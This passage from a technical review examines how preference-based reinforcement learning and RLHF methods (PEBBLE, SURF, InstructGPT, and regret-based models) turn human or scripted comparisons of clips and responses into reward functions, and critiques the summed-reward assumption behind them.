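Suppose γ is 0.99, *V̄*(*s*′) is 20, and the reward model gave this step 0.8 when the agent took it. The target for *Q* is 0.8 + 19.8 = 20.6. Later labels show that the step was a mistake, and the reward model changes its reward to −0.5. With the same *V̄*(*s*′), the target should be 19.3. Without relabelling, SAC would train *Q* towards 20.6 every time it drew the old transition, while similar new transitions pulled the estimate down.

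The summed-reward model makes relabelling easy because it predicts the reward for each step separately. To relabel a step, the system feeds its state and action to the network and stores the output, regardless of which clips included the step or whether any labeller ever saw it.

A network that gave each 50-step clip a single score would leave no obvious reward to store with each transition. An episode in these tasks lasts about 1,000 steps, so it contains about 950 overlapping clips, and a step in the middle belongs to 50 of them. Dividing each clip's score equally among its steps would produce 50 candidate rewards for that step, and averaging them would spread the credit for one good step over the 49 steps before it and the 49 after it. Assigning the whole score to the clip's last step would also fail, because the reward would depend on the preceding 49 steps, which the transition doesn't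 record.

PEBBLE therefore had a practical reason to build a clip's score from single-step rewards, unrelated to how people judge clips. This reason doesn't favour the plain sum, because a weighted sum would have supplied rewards for relabelling just as well.

### PEBBLE's results

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulation, mostly with a scripted teacher. They used locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

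| | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped | Drawer Close, Drawer Open, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press, Sweep Into |
| Segment length | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| Labels for PEBBLE | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| Runs per curve | 10 | 10 |

PEBBLE's main baseline was Preference PPO, the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO. On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, even with up to 2,100 labels, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE matched SAC and beat Preference PPO on all six robot arm tasks.

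Relabelling alone improved performance substantially in Quadruped, and exploration before labelling improved it further. Exploration also helped Preference PPO in Quadruped and Walker, so part of PEBBLE's advantage came from better early clips rather than the change of algorithm. Choosing uncertain pairs helped in Quadruped but made little difference in Walker and Cheetah.

The savings in labels were much clearer for locomotion than for the arm. At the 2017 pace of 3 to 5 seconds per pair, 50,000 labels would take a person 42 to 69 hours. Using this many labels was feasible because a program did the labelling.

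As in the 2017 experiments, longer segments worked better than single steps, and the more likely reason is again that each comparison covers more steps. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that longer segments provide more context, but a scripted teacher doesn't use context to judge behaviour.

For behaviours without a suitable reward function, the researchers labelled one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour. They used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole round and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with the 900 used by the 2017 team. In both backflip experiments, researchers who knew the system compared the clips and judged the result, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the improvement.

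Human labels can be useful even when a reward function exists. In the Walker task, the robot got the maximum score under the benchmark's own reward by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

### B-Pref: a shared benchmark

Later in 2021, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for comparing methods of this kind. It came with code for PEBBLE and Preference PPO, four of the tasks, and simulated teachers. Anyone who started from this code, as the SURF team did, inherited its summed-reward formula. Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel worked on PEBBLE, B-Pref and SURF.

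Lee and colleagues considered it unrealistic to test only with a teacher that never errs, so they designed teachers with various faults. A teacher first gives each segment of *H* steps the score

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where *r* is the task's true reward. It then chooses with the Bradley–Terry probability for the two scores. A larger β makes the choices more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives later steps more weight. Further settings add mistakes, ties and skipped questions.

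| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher sum |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry probability with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both sums are low |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the sums are close |
| Myopic | Weights recent steps more, with γ = 0.9 |

The myopic teacher represents a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. Its weights rise over the clip, a pattern that ordinary discounting can't produce, and the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight. The reward model still fits a plain sum without these weights, because Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has no information about what kind of fault its teacher has.

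All six teachers start from the rewards inside the segment. None uses state values, as a labeller judging by regret would. B-Pref can therefore test whether a method handles noisy or uneven addition of those rewards, but not how it performs when labellers judge by something else.

One of its results suggests that consistent labels help more than a correct description of the labeller. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and often poorly with Stoc, although Stoc matches the learner's formula much more closely. Apart from the limits on the size of predicted rewards, Stoc produces exactly the labels that the formula describes. The oracle doesn't match the formula, because the formula predicts frequent errors on close pairs and the oracle never makes errors.

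### SURF: pseudo-labels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) noted in *SURF* that the replay buffer contains far more pairs of segments than anyone could label. Their first addition to PEBBLE was to let the reward model label some of these pairs. If the model's predicted probability that one segment is preferred is above a threshold, SURF trains on the pair as if a teacher had chosen that segment. Otherwise it ignores the pair.

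SURF's threshold was 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the others. Under the summed-reward model, the sums must differ by ln 99, or about 4.6, to give a probability of 0.99, and by about 6.9 to give 0.999. SURF drew four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, then discarded the unlabelled pairs that fell below the threshold.

A pseudo-label always matches the preference the model already predicted. If the model gives the first segment a 0.99 probability of being preferred, the loss gradient for each predicted reward has a magnitude of at most 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a label on a pair the model rates as even. Over many updates, these small gradients make the model more confident about differences it has already learned. Park and colleagues describe this as a form of entropy minimization, a standard technique for learning from unlabelled data.

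The technique also increases the influence of the summed-reward formula. Suppose the reward model has learned to assign higher reward for distance. Given a pair like the lunging robot and the steady one, if the gap between the sums is large enough, the technique will label the lunge as better without asking a person, who might have expected the fall and chosen the steady robot. With few real labels and many pseudo-labels, much of the training data can consist of labels generated by the summed-reward model.

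### Temporal cropping

SURF's second addition makes new pairs from labelled ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with two 60-step segments and their label.
2. Draw a length between 45 and 55 steps.
3. Cut a run of that length from each segment, with a separate random starting point for each.
4. Train on the shorter pair with the original label.

One label can be used for 1,441 different pairs in this way. SURF also crops the pairs with pseudo-labels. The reasoning is that a person who prefers one clip to another would probably still prefer it if both were slightly shifted or shortened.

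SURF can crop the two segments at different starting points, but it must crop them to the same length. Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that "the preference predictor uses the accumulated sum of the reward over time". For example, suppose both segments show the same steady walk, worth 0.5 per step. If SURF cropped one to 55 steps and the other to 45, their sums would be 27.5 and 22.5, and the model would predict a 99% preference for the longer one. Training would then have to correct for a difference that only the cropping had created. B-Pref also states in a footnote that it doesn't compare segments of different lengths.

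### How much SURF gained

A scripted teacher again supplied the labels, and each curve averages five runs. Park and colleagues report in their introduction that SURF reached about 100% success on a robot-arm task with a few hundred labels, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. They don't name the task there, but judging by their detailed results, it is probably Window Open with 400 labels, where SURF matched SAC trained on the true reward and PEBBLE did much worse. SURF improved on PEBBLE in all six arm tasks and matched SAC in four.

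They add that PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to solve Window Open in its original experiments, about six times as many. This comparison is less fair than the one at 400 labels because the original experiments used 10-step segments for the arm, whereas Park and colleagues used 50 steps for PEBBLE and 60 for SURF before cropping. Each of their labels therefore covered several times as much behaviour.

For locomotion they used 100 or 1,000 labels, which they say would take a person only a few minutes. At the 2017 pace, 100 labels would take 5 to 8 minutes, but 1,000 would take 50 to 83 minutes.

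The ablation used Walker with 100 labels. Pseudo-labels improved PEBBLE considerably, and cropping improved it with or without them. The pattern was the same on two arm tasks, Window Open with 400 labels and Hammer with 10,000. Cropping also did better than multiplying the states by a random factor, which helped somewhat, and adding random noise to them, which made performance worse. The exact amount of cropping mattered little, though the widest range did slightly worse than the next widest.

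### When a crop removes the reason for the label

Cropping fails if it removes the steps that determined the labeller's choice. Suppose the task is to open a window, and a labeller compares two 60-step clips. In clip A, the arm stays still for 55 steps and slides the window open in the last five. In clip B, it moves slowly towards the handle throughout. The labeller picks clip A because the window opens at the end.

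SURF now cuts both clips to 45 steps and happens to keep the first 45 of clip A. The new pair shows a motionless arm and an arm approaching the handle, but its label still marks the motionless arm as better. Training on this pair raises the reward for staying still and lowers it for approaching the handle. With SURF's settings, about half the crops of clip A leave out all five final steps.

It would be easy to blame the labeller for judging by the ending. But the same thing happens to a labeller who adds up rewards exactly as the model assumes. Let each step of sliding the window be worth 1, each step of approaching it 0.05, and each step of standing still 0:

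| | All 60 steps | Cropped to 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for clip A | 5.00 | 0 |
| Sum for clip B | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Predicted chance of choosing A | 88% | 10% |

The crop reverses the order of the sums, so the old label is wrong by the summed-reward model's own standard.

Let *D* be the summed reward of the full preferred clip minus that of the other full clip, and let *d* be the part of *D* that comes from the removed steps. The cropped clips then differ by *D* − *d*, so their order reverses whenever *d* is greater than *D*. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and cropping removes at most 15 steps from each clip, *d* is at most 15, so cropping can't reverse the order when *D* is greater than 15. For closer pairs, cropping relies on an assumption outside the summed-reward model, that the removed steps don't decide the comparison.

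Many of the labelled pairs may well be close. SURF selects pairs for labelling on which its three reward models disagree, and in the B-Pref experiments, choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties.

The assumption is most plausible for a task like walking, where every stride earns about the same reward and 45 steps are a fair sample of 60, and least plausible when a single event matters, such as a fall or a goal. The gains on SURF's tasks suggest that wrong labels were either rare or outweighed by the extra pairs. Park and colleagues justify cropping by an intuition about human teachers, but all their labels came from a program that added up a reward, so their experiments don't show how often a person would change their mind about a cropped pair.

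Other researchers adopted SURF's cropping anyway. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes QPA, a method that takes several crops from each labelled pair, where SURF took one. A label that depended on a clip's last moments can therefore add several wrong examples to QPA's data.

### Recent methods with the same formula

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the summed-reward formula and states its assumption in nearly the same terms as PEBBLE. It changes how segments are chosen, selecting those in which the arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions, because people should find these easier to compare. It also changes exploration by rewarding the agent for visiting rarely seen states that resemble those in the labelled segments. The system still relabels its buffer with per-step rewards.

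On six Meta-World tasks with 250 to 1,000 labels each, adding these changes to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding them to another method, Meta-Reward-Net, raised it from 54% to 97%. The labels came from a scripted teacher, which finds every pair equally easy to compare, so these results can't show that people find the chosen clips easier. Ni and colleagues also trained agents in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. The best version opened a door in 85% of attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE.

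The formula also fits methods that plan ahead. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model of the environment along with the reward model. At each step, the agent simulates several courses of action and picks one for which the predicted return plus an uncertainty bonus is high. It plans 7 or 11 steps ahead, depending on the task, while the labels compare 10-step segments. This mismatch is harmless because the reward model scores each step, so the planner can add up as many rewards as it needs. It couldn't work out the value of 7 steps from a single score for a whole 10-step segment.

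With 500 to 10,000 simulated labels per task, UBP2 averaged 76% success during training on ten Meta-World tasks. Without the uncertainty bonuses and the corresponding method of choosing pairs, it averaged 63%. Nabail and colleagues note that comparisons can't distinguish the true reward from others that would produce the same choices. They take for granted that the choices come from summed rewards.

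### When a vision-language model is the labeller

Several groups in 2026 replaced the human labeller with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Many of these methods shortened the segment to a single image but kept the formula, even though a new kind of labeller may judge differently.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, write out the full sum of rewards over a segment and keep PEBBLE's exploration phase, its relabelling and SAC. But their labeller, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges single images rather than longer segments, so the sum has only one term. The labeller ranks three to five images at a time by how much progress they show. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry, treats each ranking as a series of choices, first of the best image, then of the best of the rest, and so on. With rankings of four images, agents opened a drawer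 in 86% of attempts, as often as agents trained on the true reward. They pressed a button in only 41% of attempts, compared with 88% for agents trained on the true reward.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use single images in *VLM-AR3L* because, they say, vision-language models are still less reliable at judging several images or a video. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) likewise sets the segment length to one.

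When a labeller compares single images, fitting the labels no longer requires an assumption about how the labeller adds up rewards. An image of a half-open drawer ranks above one of a closed drawer because it is closer to success, so the learned reward is partly a measure of progress, much like a state value. The agent still maximizes the sum of the predicted rewards over an episode, so it collects that value again at every step it spends in the same state. In an episode of fixed length, this still favours opening the drawer early and fully, which may be why the approach often works.

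Single images also lose the information that clips were meant to preserve. Chen and colleagues show this with a task where an agent must move clockwise around a closed loop. No position on the loop is closer to the goal than any other, so a reward based on single images failed. The agent learned the task with the help of a second model that compared the current image with an earlier one.

Some groups still use longer segments. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label trajectory segments and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the labels. A more reliable labeller checks some of them. In *CoRe* (2026), the vision-language model compares whole videos and also estimates how important each frame is. The reward model uses these estimates as weights, so the steps of a clip no longer all count equally.

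In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people still do the labelling, but they also give reasons for their choices. The reward model still computes a clip's score from per-step predictions. It also learns to predict the reasons, which give it information that the choices alone don't contain. The two clips in each comparison share the same starting point, goal and obstacles, which restores the condition that Wilson and colleagues imposed in 2012 and Christiano and colleagues dropped.

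## Language models: when the segment is a single response

Single-step segments were already standard for language models by the time these image-based methods appeared. From 2019, researchers at OpenAI adapted the 2017 method by asking people to compare whole responses to a prompt. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model gives the whole response one score, so the sum over steps has only one term.

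### From clips to responses

Three members of the 2017 team worked on the first of these projects, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labellers picked the best of four responses, because a wider choice makes better use of the time it takes to read the prompt. If *x* is the prompt, *y*ᵢ are the responses and *y*_b is the chosen one, the loss for one choice is

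$$-\log \frac{\exp r(x, y_b)}{\sum_i \exp r(x, y_i)}.$$

With two responses, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability. Models trained on 5,000 comparisons to continue a passage in a given style wrote text that labellers preferred to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time, depending on the style. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons to write summaries mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

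In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to comparing responses in pairs, and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, which applied the method to general requests from customers. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

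For a pair of responses, the predicted probability is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[\,r(x, y^1) - r(x, y^2)\,]\big)}.$$

The formula for clips has the sum Σₜ *r̂*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) where this one has the single term *r*(*x*, *y*). The logistic curve and the cross-entropy loss are the same. The differences are in what goes into the curve:

| | Clips | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Sum of 15 to 60 predicted rewards | One predicted reward |
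| Starting point | Usually different | The same prompt |
| Change to the rewards that leaves every prediction the same | Adding a constant to every step, if the clips are equally long | Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt |

The responses can differ in length because each has one reward, however many words it contains. Ouyang and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, and they choose the constant so that responses written by labellers score zero on average. The choice of constant is harmless as long as every episode consists of one response.

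The shared prompt makes the comparison fairer, as the shared starting state did in the 2012 work of Wilson and colleagues. But the labels then don't show how responses to different prompts compare. The scores would fit the labels just as well if every response to one prompt scored 5 points higher. This is a problem only if someone adds up scores from different prompts, as one would over the turns of a conversation.

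### Discounting and later turns

Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that comparisons of one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor. The discounted sum of a segment is Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ, which is just *r*₀ when the only step is *t* = 0. The summed-reward model therefore predicts the same labels for every γ, although the best policy often depends on γ.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a vague question. The chatbot can guess what the user means, or it can ask for clarification and give a better answer in the next turn.

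| | Reward this turn | Reward next turn | Return with γ = 0 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If labellers judge by the reward for this turn, the reward model learns a difference of 0.8 and predicts that they will prefer the guess 69% of the time. Asking is the better policy when 0.2 + 2γ is more than 1, or γ is above 0.4, but the designer can't tell from the comparisons whether γ is that high.

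In practice, designers have implicitly set γ to 0 between turns. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in what they call a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) object that this makes γ 0, which they call an "unexplained decision" for systems that hold conversations, such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow. The objection doesn't apply to the summarization work, since nothing follows a summary. But a chatbot that maximizes only the reward for the current turn would guess in the example above, and the user would be worse off.

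### Reading the score as an optimal advantage

Knox and colleagues propose another interpretation, in which labellers judge a response by its regret. The learned score is then not a reward but an optimal advantage, which measures how much an action changes the expected return compared with acting optimally. It is zero for the best action and negative for the others:

$$A^*(x, y) = Q^*(x, y) - V^*(x).$$

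Here *Q*\*(*x*, *y*) is the return expected after giving response *y* and acting optimally from then on, and *V*\*(*x*) is the state value. With γ = 1, the two actions in the example have *Q*\* values of 1 and 2.2. If no other response is better, the state value is 2.2, so guessing has an advantage of −1.2 and asking has an advantage of 0. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the clarifying question is now 77%.

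On this interpretation, picking the highest-scoring response at each turn is correct for the whole conversation. The score already includes the response's effect on later turns, so the algorithm doesn't need to count that effect again, and the choice of γ during training no longer matters.

Under the new interpretation, the network, the loss and the choice of response stay the same, and Knox and colleagues say that the same code would run. The interpretation would matter if someone wanted to learn a reward that a chatbot could add up over a conversation, for example to learn from how its conversations turned out. Under the summed-reward model, the designer would have to pick γ arbitrarily. Under the regret model, learning the reward requires a different algorithm, which has to estimate the optimal advantages under the current reward and update that estimate whenever the reward changes. Knox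 and colleagues acknowledge that this is a research challenge for tasks as complex as those of language models.

They offer this as a more consistent account of why the training works, but don't test it on people comparing responses. It seems plausible that a labeller would see the point of a clarifying question, but less plausible that they would foresee a response's effect ten turns later. The comparisons can't show which kind of judgement labellers make, because one unrestricted score per response can fit either.

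*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on regret and compares it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the smaller of the paper's two main models had a length-adjusted win rate of 37% after training on regret and 24% after DPO. Another method, KTO, did better than the regret method on the Arena-Hard benchmark at both model sizes. The training labels were synthetic, so the results show that the regret formula can be useful but not that people judge by regret.

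### One action or many tokens

A language model faces two decision problems, one inside the other. In the outer problem, the model gives a response and the user replies, so a whole response is one action. In the inner problem, the model produces that response, and each token is an action. Because the model chooses the tokens one at a time, summed reward may still seem to apply to a single response, which Knox and colleagues call a common source of confusion.

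The labels and the reward model belong to the outer problem. As Lambert describes, researchers usually make a reward model by giving a language model a small extra layer that outputs one number. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe takes this number at the last token and discards it at every other token. The loss contains no information about how much each token contributed.

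Reinforcement learning treats each token of the response as a step. The reward model gives one score for the whole response, at the final token. The language model also receives a small penalty at each token for departing from what it would have written before this training. The algorithm adds up these amounts over tokens, but the sum is not used to predict what labellers prefer.

The discount factor also differs between the two problems. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1 between tokens, so the score at the end counts fully for the first word. Knox and colleagues criticize a discount factor of 0 between turns, and a chatbot's training can use both values at once.

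### Bringing the sum back

One score at the end of a long response gives the model little information about which parts were good, so several recent methods divide the score among parts of the response. *TGDPO* (2025) and *MT-RewardTree* (2025) both write the score as a sum of token rewards, which returns to the 2017 formula with tokens in place of time steps.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that single tokens are too small to score individually, since many are fragments of words with no clear meaning. They cut each response into short phrases, starting a new one wherever the next token is hard to predict. Their reward model scores each phrase, and they fit it to the comparisons using the average of these scores rather than the sum. They chose the average after looking at examples from their data,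 and say that other datasets may need a different rule. They acknowledge more openly than most that the rule for combining rewards is an assumption about what people prefer.

The average also deals with unequal lengths, because adding a constant to every phrase's reward raises both responses' averages equally, even if one has more phrases. However, the language model is then trained to maximize the sum, so the same constant affects how long its responses should be, and the comparisons don't determine that constant. This may partly explain why normalizing the rewards had a large effect. Without it, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31% to 20%, and responses became longer.

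The table shows how the choice of unit affected the win rates of one small model, with GPT-4o as the main judge.

| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Short phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

Smaller units helped only up to a point. When Yin and colleagues used the whole-response reward model to score phrases, the language model's win rate fell from 19% before training to 14% after. A score learned for complete responses evidently can't be applied to their parts.

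Other work sums over the steps of an agent's task, such as finding and buying a product on a website. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two complete attempts at the same task. Each step includes the agent's reasoning and the action it takes. A second language model, π_φ, learns to make the steps of successful attempts more probable than they were under the agent's previous policy, π_old. The score of an attempt τ is

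$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)},$$

where β sets the scale. The two sides are equal because the probability of a series of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action, and the logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each term then serves as the reward for one step. The sum comes from the rules of probability and needs no theory of how a labeller adds things up.

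None of the labels came from humans. In the shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle, a program marked an attempt as better if it had any success. An agent that wandered for ten steps and bought the right item would beat one that searched efficiently and bought the wrong one. In conversations between simulated characters, the label depended on whether a score for reaching the character's goal was above 6 out of 10.

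Adding the step rewards to an algorithm that otherwise used only the final outcome raised success from 77% to 87% in the shopping task and from 86% to 92% in the puzzle, averaged over three runs. In single runs, rewards for steps also did better than rewards for tokens, with success rates of 89% to 82% in the shopping task and 93% to 89% in the puzzle. In the hard conversation scenarios, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, which is about 2% and 7%, although Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14% and 48%.

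Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for larger units in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*. They sum rewards over all the tokens in a conversation, in which a language model plays the user, and fit the total to a score for the conversation's outcome. The problem of dividing credit within a clip recurred here, as the rewards for individual tokens fluctuated during training while the totals for each turn settled quickly.

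### Is this evidence for summing over clips?

In 2022, Knox and colleagues listed twelve works as relying on summed reward. Five of them train language models on single responses. These five use the same formula as the other seven, but they would work just as well if people never judged by adding up rewards. A reward model that reads a whole response can give it a low score for one false sentence, however good the rest is. A sum over sentences can't represent that rule in general, for the same reason that summed reward couldn't represent the 2017 rule about Ant standing upright.

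In tasks that end after one response, such as summarization, two summaries of the same post are like two whole episodes from the same starting state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the summed-reward and regret models make identical predictions about such episodes if chance plays no part in what follows each action.

InstructGPT's success does support the rest of the method, since comparisons and a logistic curve were evidently good enough to train a useful score. Its reward models predicted 72% of choices by the labellers whose comparisons trained them and 70% of choices by other labellers, while labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The newer methods show that splitting a score into parts can help a model learn, but Yin and colleagues got their results with an average rather than a sum, and Liu and colleagues used labels based on outcomes. None of this shows that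 a person comparing two clips from the middle of different episodes adds up what happens in each.

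## What a direct test against human choices found

In 2022, five years after the Atari and robot experiments, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a small game and asked them to compare short clips of play. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's summed reward and check it against people's choices. Summed reward predicted the choices better than chance, but regret predicted them more accurately.

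### Regret as a rival to the sum

In a task where chance plays no part, the regret of a segment σ, the alternative score introduced earlier, is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the segment's rewards plus the best return possible afterward. Regret is therefore the return lost through the segment's decisions.

It is also a sum over steps, though not of rewards. Without chance, the return from taking action *a*ₜ and then acting optimally is *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + *V*\*(*s*ₜ₊₁). If we subtract the state value from this at each step and add up the results, all the intermediate state values cancel, so

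$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where *A*\* is the optimal advantage. The regret model puts this score into the usual logistic curve, with lower regret counting as better. In tasks with chance, Knox and colleagues use the version with advantages, which ignores luck: buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if it wins, whereas the sum counts only the winnings.

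The paper gives two examples where the models disagree. In the first, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps away from the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps towards it. In the second, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. The other shows a car escaping an imminent crash with only a scrape. The table uses an assumed starting distance of five steps to the goal and assumed penalties of 100 points for a crash and 1 for a scrape.

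| Clip | Value at start | Sum of rewards | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Car about to hit the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts an even split between the first two clips, while the regret model predicts a 98% chance that people will prefer the clip heading for the goal. For the cars, the summed-reward model predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the one about to crash, while the regret model predicts with near certainty that they will prefer the escape.

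Knox and colleagues write that the escaping car's state value improves greatly during the clip. By their own definition, it improves only by the penalty for the scrape, because state value is calculated for the best possible driver, who would have escaped anyway. A person watching would probably think the car had been in serious danger, so people's sense of how good a situation is can differ from the state value in the formula.

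The two models still agree if chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and finish at the end of an episode. Whole episodes that start in the same state meet the last two conditions.

### The delivery study

The study used the van delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later reused, on a map of 10 by 10 cells. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money and learned that the goal was for the van to make as much money as possible. They played practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then two rounds on the study's map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. For each pair, they could choose one clip, call the two equal, or answer that they couldn't tell. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

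Of the 143 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. Both models treat hitting a sheep as very bad, so the second exclusion doesn't obviously favour either. But the results come only from the third of participants who understood the game and paid attention.

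The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree. This made the test more sensitive, but the gap between the models might be smaller for clips chosen at random.

They also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. The first batch of 1,437 did not determine the level of the rewards, which led to the model's severe failure described earlier. In some of the new pairs, only one clip reached the end of an episode. In others, both did, but after different numbers of moves. Knox and colleagues give the size of this batch as 311, but the total implies 375. Their main results use both batches, so they are more favorable to the summed-reward model than results from the first batch alone would have been.

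### How well each model predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues fitted the scale of the rewards on nine tenths of the comparisons and measured the cross-entropy loss on the rest, repeating this until every comparison had been in the test set. The last column shows each loss as the typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
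| Even odds for every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

None of the models predicts single choices well, partly because the loss is at least 0.69 whenever someone calls two clips equal, whatever the model predicts. Regret's advantage over the sum is small for each comparison, but the full set of 1,812 answers is about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under the sum. This figure overstates the certainty, because answers from the same person aren't independent, but it would be hard to attribute the whole difference to chance.

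The model in the last row gives separate weights to the start value, the sum of rewards and the end value. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the summed-reward model, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the regret model. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People apparently cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards within it. They also adjusted for where it started, but only about half as much as the regret model assumes.

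Knox and colleagues also looked at two groups of pairs, one in which the clips' sums differed by one point and one in which they differed by two. If people judged only by the sum, state values would not affect their choices within either group. But people tended to choose the clip whose state value rose more, with a correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups. This is the clearest evidence against the summed-reward model, because it doesn't depend on the logistic curve or on regret being the right alternative.

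### Policies learned from the comparisons

Knox and colleagues then tested whether a better description of people leads to better behaviour. Learning a reward with the regret model requires re-estimating the state values whenever the reward changes. They estimated the values using a set of 70 policies. For each policy, they calculated how much of each reward feature, such as coins or brick cells, it would encounter from each state. They could then quickly calculate how well each policy would score from each state under a candidate reward, and they used roughly the highest score as the state's value. They left out any policy that was optimal under the true reward, so that the set didn't contain the answer.

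They first tested both models without people, on 100 randomly generated versions of the game. Each model labelled pairs of clips by its own rule and then learned a reward from those labels. The table shows the number of versions in which the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

| Comparisons per task | Regret | Summed reward |
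|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret's advantage was statistically significant for every number of comparisons tested except three. This suggests that labels based on regret would be more useful if people gave them, but it doesn't show how people judge.

Two further experiments with simulated labels weaken the case for regret. In the first, Knox and colleagues trained each model on labels generated by the other. The summed-reward model learned better from regret labels than the regret model did from summed-reward labels, so wrongly assuming regret may do more harm than wrongly assuming summed reward. In the second, the difference between the models depended on clip length, and they did about equally well with 20-step clips and no labelling mistakes.

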